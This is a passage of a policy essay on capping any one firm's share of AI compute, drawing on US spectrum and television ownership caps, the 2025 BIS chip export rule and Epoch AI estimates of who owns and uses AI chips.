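When the spectrum cap ended in January 2003, the United States had six national mobile carriers. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, which left four. T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, which left three, not counting the small network that DISH and later EchoStar tried to build.

The FCC's draft repeal of the television cap cites wireless as a success for flexible review, but again gives no figures on prices or investment. Some evidence supports the claim. The official US price index for mobile service is lower than it was in 2003, even before adjusting for inflation, and carriers have spent tens of billions of dollars a year on their networks. But prices had also been falling under the cap, and better technology would have lowered them under almost any rule.

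The strongest American evidence for keeping a fourth carrier comes from AT&T's failed attempt to buy T-Mobile in 2011. The Justice Department sued to block the deal, and AT&T gave up. In 2013 T-Mobile dropped the two-year contracts that customers disliked and began to take business from its larger rivals. Case-by-case review protected competition that time without a cap, but about eight years after AT&T withdrew, officials let the number of carriers fall from four to three.

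Comparisons between countries suggest that both sides are partly right. *Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2018) studied 33 countries from 2002 to 2014 and estimated that an average merger from four carriers to three raised customers' bills by about 16% and each remaining carrier's investment by about 19%. The study found no clear change in total investment. Supporters of mergers quote the 19% figure, but it is per carrier, and three equal carriers that each spend 19% more still spend less in total than four did.

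A limit of 25% of all usable spectrum would have stopped three companies from holding everything, but it might not have preserved a strong fourth carrier, because it would not have supplied that carrier with customers or money. EchoStar had plenty of spectrum and still attracted few customers. A compute cap could fail in the same way, leaving spare chips with firms that can't build anything people want to use.

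### Television

*Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) examines how local television news changes when a large group buys a station. In September 2017 Sinclair bought Bonten, a small group with 14 stations in ten markets. The study uses transcripts from 743 stations between June and December of that year. To estimate the effect of the purchase, it compares the ten Bonten stations that produced their own news with other stations in the same markets. A hurricane or a scandal in Washington should have affected coverage in both groups alike, so the purchase probably caused any gap that opened after the sale.

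Coverage of national politics at the purchased stations rose by about three percentage points relative to the others, from a typical level of around 12%. The increase equals about 54 seconds of a half-hour newscast, and a cut of about 25 seconds in local politics accounts for roughly half of it. The language in political stories also moved to the right, by about the difference between an ordinary local station and a noticeably conservative one.

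Viewers hadn't asked for the change. The stations Sinclair bought lost about 600 households, too few to distinguish from no change, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 700. Cost was probably part of the motive, since Sinclair can make a national story once and show it on every station it owns. Sinclair also increased coverage of Trump's scandals about as much as coverage of foreign policy, whereas a purely partisan owner might have played down the scandals.

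This study is careful, but it covers ten stations, one buyer and less than four months after the sale. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) extended it to 216 purchases by the three largest groups, using transcripts from 2013 to 2019. They counted how often each newscast mentioned local places, which was about 15 times on average.

| Buyer | Change in local mentions per newscast | Change in advertising time |
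|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | Down 1.6 | Up 6.4% |
| Nexstar | Up 1.2 | Up 4.3% |
| Gray | No clear change | No clear change |

The FCC's draft cites this as evidence that effects vary from merger to merger, which is a reasonable reading and supports judging deals separately. Martin and colleagues warned against using their results to argue for a more hands-off approach. Most of the markets they studied had several stations with their own news, and local ownership rules generally kept one group from controlling more than one of the top four stations. Competitors could therefore cover what a purchased station dropped.

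The broadcasters' trade association reports that the number of station groups fell from 140 to 62 between November 2011 and November 2023, while hours of local news rose by 49.7%. But the number of stations counted also rose, from 939 to 1,139, so hours per station rose by only 23%, from about 81 to 100. That is still a substantial increase, but the figures don't show how much of the extra news was original, or how much stations would have added under their old owners.

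Individual examples are more persuasive when the station had no local news to cut. Scripps told the FCC that a Salt Lake City station it bought in 2021 went from no local news to 25 hours a week, and one in Las Vegas from none to 21.5.

All of this growth happened while the national cap was in force, which makes it weaker evidence for either side. If larger groups produced more news under a 39% limit, the limit did not prevent them from doing so. Martin and colleagues say the cap was binding, or close to it, for all three groups during their study, so they could observe companies growing up to the limit but not far past it. The results don't show what a group would do with stations in 70% or 80% of American homes.

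The cap also allowed considerable concentration. *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant* (Andrews, 2019) reports that five companies controlled 37% of local television stations by 2016. Martin and colleagues report that the three largest groups account for 40% of stations that produce local news.

### The missing measure of political power

Most of these studies measure prices, programmes or minutes of coverage. The deposit cap's supporters were worried about power, and a low interest rate or a good choice of radio formats is weak evidence of how much power a firm has.

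Television research comes closest to testing whether a cap did its job. Martin and colleagues used large national surveys to check whether people knew less about their member of Congress after a big group bought a local station. They found no detectable effect, perhaps because the other local stations hadn't changed. They also cite other researchers who linked Sinclair's programming to presidential vote shares. Influence over voters is one kind of political power, and probably the easiest to measure.

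Influence over officials is much harder to see. Bank of America's failure to get the deposit cap changed in 2007 suggests that a bank with 9% of deposits could not get its way alone. But one public failure proves little, since a powerful company may get what it wants privately, or officials may avoid annoying it without being asked. A researcher could compare what large and small firms ask of government with what they get, especially when rivals ask for the opposite. The comparison would still mislead if the strongest firms asked only for what they expected to get.

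So the dispersal argument for caps remains largely untested, which isn't evidence against it. But a legislature that adopted a compute cap for this reason would be acting on a judgement about risk, and should expect critics to ask for results that nobody has collected.

### What to record from the first day

A law capping compute could at least avoid the worst gaps in the older records by requiring someone to collect the right data from the start.

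| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Each large firm's compute, owned and rented, every quarter from at least a year before the cap begins | Whether the largest firm, the top five and the whole market moved differently |
| Orders that firms cancelled and deals they dropped because of the cap | Where the cap actually held a firm back |
| Rental prices, waiting times and refusals to rent | Whether smaller developers could get compute |
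| New developers, how much compute they obtained and whether they survived | Whether dispersing chips also dispersed the market |
| Lobbying, meetings with officials, and requests for waivers with their outcomes | Some signs of political influence |

The second row is easy to overlook because firms rarely apply for permission to do something a cap clearly forbids, so a regulator's files may be nearly empty even when the cap is working. The files may also be empty because no firm is near the limit, and only a record of abandoned plans would distinguish the two cases. Firms might exaggerate these plans to make the cap look costly, so cancelled contracts are stronger evidence than a company's statements about what it wanted to buy.

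The agency should also keep reporting the old measure for a few years whenever it changes how it counts compute. If it revised how it converts between types of chips and reported only the new figures, a firm's share could seem to fall even though its data centres hadn't changed.

The hardest part of judging a compute cap would be finding a comparison group. Berry and Waldfogel had 243 radio markets under different limits, and Martin and McCrain had rival stations in the same towns. A national compute cap would apply to perhaps five or ten firms at once. Countries without a cap would be an imperfect comparison, because the same companies operate in many of them and could move their spending there.

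A forecast published in advance is probably the best substitute. Before the cap took effect, the agency could use binding chip orders and construction contracts to estimate the share each firm would hold in three years without it. Suppose it forecast 35% for the largest firm and 70% for the top five, and three years later the actual figures were 24% and 72%. If the forecast was sound, the cap lowered the largest firm's share by 11 points but did nothing to disperse the market. The agency should have an outside body make the forecast, since its own officials would be tempted to forecast high shares to make the cap look effective.

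## Drafting a compute cap and testing it against the three records

The American export rule of January 2025, with its 7% limit for most foreign countries, restricted where a firm could put its chips but not how many it could own at home. Someone drafting a cap on a firm's total therefore has no American text to copy. But researchers have published estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, and these are good enough to test a draft against.

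### The export rule of 2025

The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips. If BIS approved a company as a validated end user, the company did not need to apply for every shipment, but the approval came with limits on the company as a whole.

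| Route | Who could use it | Limit on one company |
|---|---|---|
| Universal approval | Firms based in the US or 18 close allies | At least 75% of its AI compute in those countries and at most 7% in any one other country; American firms also had to keep half in the US |
| National approval | Firms based almost anywhere except arms-embargoed countries such as China | About 320,000 H100-equivalents in each approved country, through 2027 |
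| Small orders | Most other buyers outside embargoed countries | About 1,700 H100-equivalents a year |

Suppose an American firm with universal approval had 1 million H100-equivalents. It could put up to 70,000 of them in India and had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. If it built another million at home, its allowance for India would double to 140,000. The percentages were shares of the firm's own compute, so the more it owned, the more it could send abroad.

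The limit of 320,000 looks more like the old 45 MHz cap, because it was a fixed quantity for one company in one area. It did not limit the company's worldwide total, since a firm could seek approval in several countries. The small-order route was another weakness. Companies without either approval had to share a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country, but small orders did not count towards it, so thirty separate buyers could together bring in 51,000 outside the quota.

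BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented the rule as a way to protect national security while advancing American AI. The rule was not meant to disperse compute among American firms. Companies were due to comply on 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), but BIS dropped the rule shortly before then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement. The policy database AGORA now lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

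### Two proposals that come close

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes two hard limits that governments could adjust. No AI model's output could take more than 10^27 operations to produce, including training, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. He wants an international agreement that includes at least the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, which he believes nobody could control.

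These limits apply to one model or system, so, like other training thresholds, they leave a firm's total compute uncapped. About 50,000 H100s running at their peak 8-bit rate can do 10^20 operations a second, so a company with 5 million H100-equivalents could run a hundred such systems side by side. Aguirre wants to stop any one system from becoming too capable, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether one firm or a hundred firms own the systems.

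*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) does propose regulating the firm. It suggests that a law should cover a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passes some amount. The developer would then have duties, which the paper leaves open, but could keep growing. The threshold therefore works more like the spectrum screen than the spectrum cap.

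But their reasons for choosing the firm are useful to anyone drafting a cap. A regulator that limits training compute has to decide whether to count the computation that produced synthetic training data, or the work lost when a run failed halfway. If one model helped design the next, it also has to decide whether the first model's training counts towards the second's. A regulator that counts a firm's chips avoids these questions.

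### Who owns the world's AI compute

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each share below is Epoch's estimate for that owner divided by the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by then.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
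| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | just over 1 million | just over 5% |

The five American companies held 71% between them, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

The estimate of Google's compute is too uncertain to show whether the company is above or below a 25% cap. Most of that compute is in TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself. Epoch estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If the table's other figures are right, Google's share could be anywhere from about 22% to 27%.

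A 10% cap would be just as awkward to apply to Meta. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group inferred most holdings from Nvidia's revenue, analysts' estimates and the owners' capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's assumed share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% to about 13%, because Meta's spending had grown too fast for the lower figure to seem plausible. That adjustment is sensible for research, but a regulator would need the sales records to block a purchase by Meta.

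Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also assigns ownership informally, crediting some jointly owned compute to the technology company involved and rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. On that basis, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much compute developers use, which changes the ranking completely.

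| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's share depends on how many of the chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a lag of three to six months between sale and use, which leaves 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using 11% of that compute at the higher estimate and 15% at the lower one. Both shares exceed a 10% limit, but its share of all chips sold, 9%, does not.

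These figures are almost a year old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in its third quarter alone, or 40% of the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025.

### Three drafts

The tests below assume that every owner's compute grew 2.6 times during 2026 and will grow at the same rate until the end of 2028. On that assumption, the world has about 52 million H100-equivalents today and will have about 350 million in two years. Each owner's share stays as it was at the end of 2025. Actual shares will change, as the rise from 63% to 71% shows, but holding them fixed makes it easy to see the effect of each draft's wording.

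The first draft follows the deposit cap:

> No firm may acquire a company that owns AI chips if the buyer would then own more than 10% of the world's AI compute.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and probably Meta already have more than 10% of the world's AI compute. They could keep building, but they could not buy any company that owns even a few AI chips, so the final text would need an exception for trivial amounts. Oracle could still buy companies with up to about 5%. Under the growth assumption, none of this changes by the end of 2028.

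A buyer blocked from acquiring a company could rent its compute instead. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, in a deal that Epoch AI says could cost up to $15 billion a year. A buyer that wants the company itself, perhaps for its staff, could get around the block if the target sold its chips to a leasing firm a week before the merger and the buyer rented them back a week after.

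The ban on purchases would matter most in a crash. A distressed company wants cash for its data centres straight away and may have no time to arrange leases, so the ban would be harder to avoid. Tom Wheeler, who argued against the spectrum cap in 1999 when he represented the mobile carriers, warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb failing rivals, as happened after the railroad busts, unless regulators act first.

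The second draft copies the television cap, including a version of the UHF discount:

> No firm may own more than 39% of the world's AI compute. Chips that a firm designs for its own use count at half their capacity.

One argument for the discount is that it would encourage companies to develop alternatives to Nvidia's chips, much as the FCC's early rules tried to get broadcasters to invest in UHF. But Google would gain far more from it than anyone else. Google's own chips make up 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, so the discount would cut its counted share from 25% to 15%. If it kept the same mix, it could own 65% of the world's compute before reaching the limit, and with only its own chips it could own 78%.

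So the 39% cap binds no firm today, and it would bind none in two years even if Google's compute grew a third faster than the world's. Google would then own 44% of the total but would count as owning 27%. A firm that did get close to the cap could order more chips of its own design.

The discount would also start arguments unrelated to how much compute is too much. Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Under the wording above, a TPU counts as half a chip if Google owns it but a whole chip if Anthropic does. Anthropic would reasonably ask for the same treatment, and the discount would extend beyond its original purpose.

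The third draft is a fixed amount, like the 45 MHz cap:

> No firm may own more than 13 million H100-equivalents of AI compute.

That is a quarter of today's estimated total, the same proportion as the spectrum cap's 45 of 180 MHz. Google is already at the limit, and the others will reach it soon.

| Owner | Estimated holding today | Reaches 13 million in |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13 million | now |
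| Microsoft | 9.1 million | 4 to 5 months |
| Amazon | 6.5 million | 9 months |
| Meta | 6.0 million | 10 months |
| Oracle | 2.6 million | 20 months |

By the end of 2028, a cap of 13 million would be under 4% of the world total, and a law aimed at Google would be restricting Oracle, which has a fifth of Google's compute. The cheapest way around the cap is to sell chips to a financing company and lease them back. The firm no longer owns the chips but keeps using them in the same building, and it pays the financier a margin plus some fees.

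| Draft | Over the limit today | Over it at the end of 2028 | Cheapest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, purchases of companies only | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, probably Meta | The same firms | Rent the other company's chips |
| 39%, own designs count half | Nobody | Nobody | Order more chips of one's own design |
| 13 million H100-equivalents | Nobody, with Google at the limit | All five | Sell the chips and lease them back |

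All three drafts count only the compute a firm owns, so OpenAI and Anthropic could grow indefinitely without breaching any of them. Suppose instead that the law counts compute towards both its owner and its user, and that both labs' use keeps growing a third faster than the world total, as Epoch assumed in one illustration. OpenAI's share would rise from 11% at the end of 2025 to about 15% today and 26% at the end of 2028. Anthropic's would rise from 7% to 18% over the same three years.

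A better draft would cap a firm's share of compute at 20%, count every chip at its full capacity, and cover compute that the firm builds, buys or rents. Google would exceed the cap today even on the lowest estimate, and OpenAI would exceed it around the start of 2028. I wouldn't put much weight on that date, but this draft at least restricts firms because of how much compute they control.

### Where the comparison breaks down

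A compute regulator would have no approval step like the FCC's licensing or the Federal Reserve's merger review. BIS had one for chips leaving the country, but an American firm needs no comparable permission to own the American-designed chips it buys for a data centre in Texas.

The natural place for a new checkpoint is the seller. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's AI compute. A law could forbid suppliers to deliver a large order until the buyer presents a certificate that it has room under the cap. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so this requirement would have to extend to whoever finally installs the chips. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The only independent suppliers of Google's TPUs are the companies that help make them, such as Broadcom, so the law would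 have to name those companies too.

Aguirre's essay also describes a security feature that would let a chip do only a set amount of work before it needs a new digital permit. He says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Owning a chip would then be a bit more like holding a broadcast licence, since the regulator could decline to renew the permit. The government would also be able to shut off a private company's computers. Aguirre expects people to raise privacy and surveillance objections even to a system that reports only how much computing a chip has done.

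Applying a cap to chips that a company already owns raises a legal problem that the FCC mostly avoided, because the Communications Act lets a licence holder use a frequency for a limited time but not own it. Courts have long ordered firms to sell assets in antitrust cases, but those firms had broken a law. A company told to sell chips it had bought legally would probably ask for compensation under the Constitution. This is another reason to stop growth at the limit and save forced sales for violations.

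Location is a bigger difference. A television station in Malaysia can't broadcast to Ohio, and a carrier that wants to serve Chicago needs spectrum in Chicago, but a model running in a Malaysian data centre can return an answer to Chicago in a second or two. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If an American law counted only chips on American soil, a firm near the limit could build its next data centre abroad.

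The law could count a firm's chips worldwide, as long as the firm does enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it. That covers every company in the ownership table except the Chinese ones. Chips in a data centre that the American firm rents from a foreign owner are harder to count, because the lease may be in a country whose government won't hand it over. The regulator could require the American tenant to disclose the lease, and the law could make hiding one an offence. Export licences would also help if BIS used them to make foreign owners of American chips report who was using them.

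Technical progress also changes what a given amount of compute can do. The value of a dollar of deposits changes only with inflation. Spectrum is more like compute, since each generation of mobile technology carried more traffic over the same frequencies. But carriers bought that technology from the same few equipment makers and got it at about the same time, while an AI developer can keep a better method secret.

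Suppose two firms each have 20% of the world's compute, and one finds a way to get the same results with half the computation. Until the other catches up, that firm can do as much as a firm with 40% could using the old method, while staying well within the law. A compute cap can't prevent this, but it does stop the firm from having both the better method and twice the chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding just a few months after o1's release. They use this to argue against thresholds based on training compute, and they are right that such a threshold would have missed o3-mini. But both models also give better answers when they use more compute to answer. If performance depends more on how much compute a firm can use to run its models, the firm's total compute becomes a better measure.

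The unit would still need updating. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed. By its figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the total in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent had about 1.8 times as much capacity to run agents as a year earlier. A count of operations leaves out a chip's memory speed, as the H20 showed. A firm could therefore replace its old chips with new ones and run many more agents while reporting the same total.

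### Lost scale

Businesses would probably object first that large AI systems need large firms, and that a cap would keep the best developers from building them. Based on the figures for 2025, a 20% cap would have hindered developers very little. It would have allowed one firm 3.2 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation, nearly twice what OpenAI used. Epoch AI says that a lab with 1 million could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

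A ban on further growth would not hurt Google much either. Google has about 25% of the total, and its share would fall to 20% once everyone else's compute had grown by a third. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, that would take less than four months. The pause would be expensive for a company with half-built data centres, but it would not stop AI development in the United States.

The cap would restrict developers more in later years. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together go from a fifth of the world's compute to about four fifths within five years. A 20% cap for each would stop them at two fifths. A firm at the limit could still grow as fast as the world total, which in recent years would have meant more than doubling annually, but it could not increase its share. If the next important discovery needs one developer with half of the world's chips, the cap would delay it,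 though nobody knows whether such a discovery exists. The FCC at least had evidence that a carrier could run efficiently with less than 45 MHz, and a compute regulator should look for comparable evidence before choosing a number.

While supply is tight, capping the biggest buyers may leave more chips for universities and smaller developers, at lower prices. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, and it considered purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

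### Foreign rivals

At the moment, there is strong evidence against the objection that Congress would be holding American firms back while China invests heavily in its own. All Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. One American firm at a 20% cap would have nearly four times as much. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

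The ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, and both could be significant. Epoch found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia, but doubted that smuggling could come close to making up a gap of millions of chips.

The objection is stronger against a low cap. If China had given all its compute to one developer, that developer would have had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about as much as Anthropic. A 5% cap on American firms would therefore have let a single Chinese project match the largest of them. The fixed limit of 13 million carries the same risk because it gets tighter every month and doesn't apply in China. A percentage of the world total is safer, since growth in China would raise the limit for American firms.

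A cap's effect on the country's total compute also depends on who buys the chips that the capped firm would have bought. If other American firms buy them, the country has as much compute as before, divided among more firms. If no other American firm can afford the data centres or get the electricity, the chips may go abroad or never be made.

### The regulator's favourites

Besides granting waivers, officials could favour a firm by delaying a rival's certificate or choosing a conversion rate that suits the firm. The half-count for a firm's own chips would have let Google leave about 2 million H100-equivalents out of its total at the end of 2025, but would not have helped a company that bought all its chips from Nvidia. Most people reading the bill would take this one-sentence rule for a technical detail.

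Delay is even easier to hide. Suppose a developer has 10% of the world's compute and an official delays its certificate for six months while everyone else's compute grows 2.6-fold a year. The developer's share drops to about 6.4% without any formal refusal.

I think this is the strongest of the three objections, because the problem grows as compute becomes more valuable, and the history of television shows how much firms will spend to influence a counting rule. Case-by-case review doesn't solve it, because it gives officials discretion over every deal. A cap written into statute gives them less, provided the law also controls the ways around it. Certificates could be issued automatically after ten working days unless the agency gives written reasons for refusing, and a firm that is refused should be able to go to court at once. The agency could publish every conversion rate with the calculation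 behind it, so that a rival could see within an hour which company a change helped.

Large firms may also come to like the cap. Five companies at 20% each could own all the world's compute and still comply, and the agency would then deal mostly with those five. If Google had to limit its compute today, Microsoft, at 17%, could take up part of the difference, and the top five might still hold 71%. Smaller developers would need help beyond the cap, such as a right to rent compute from the large owners on fair terms.
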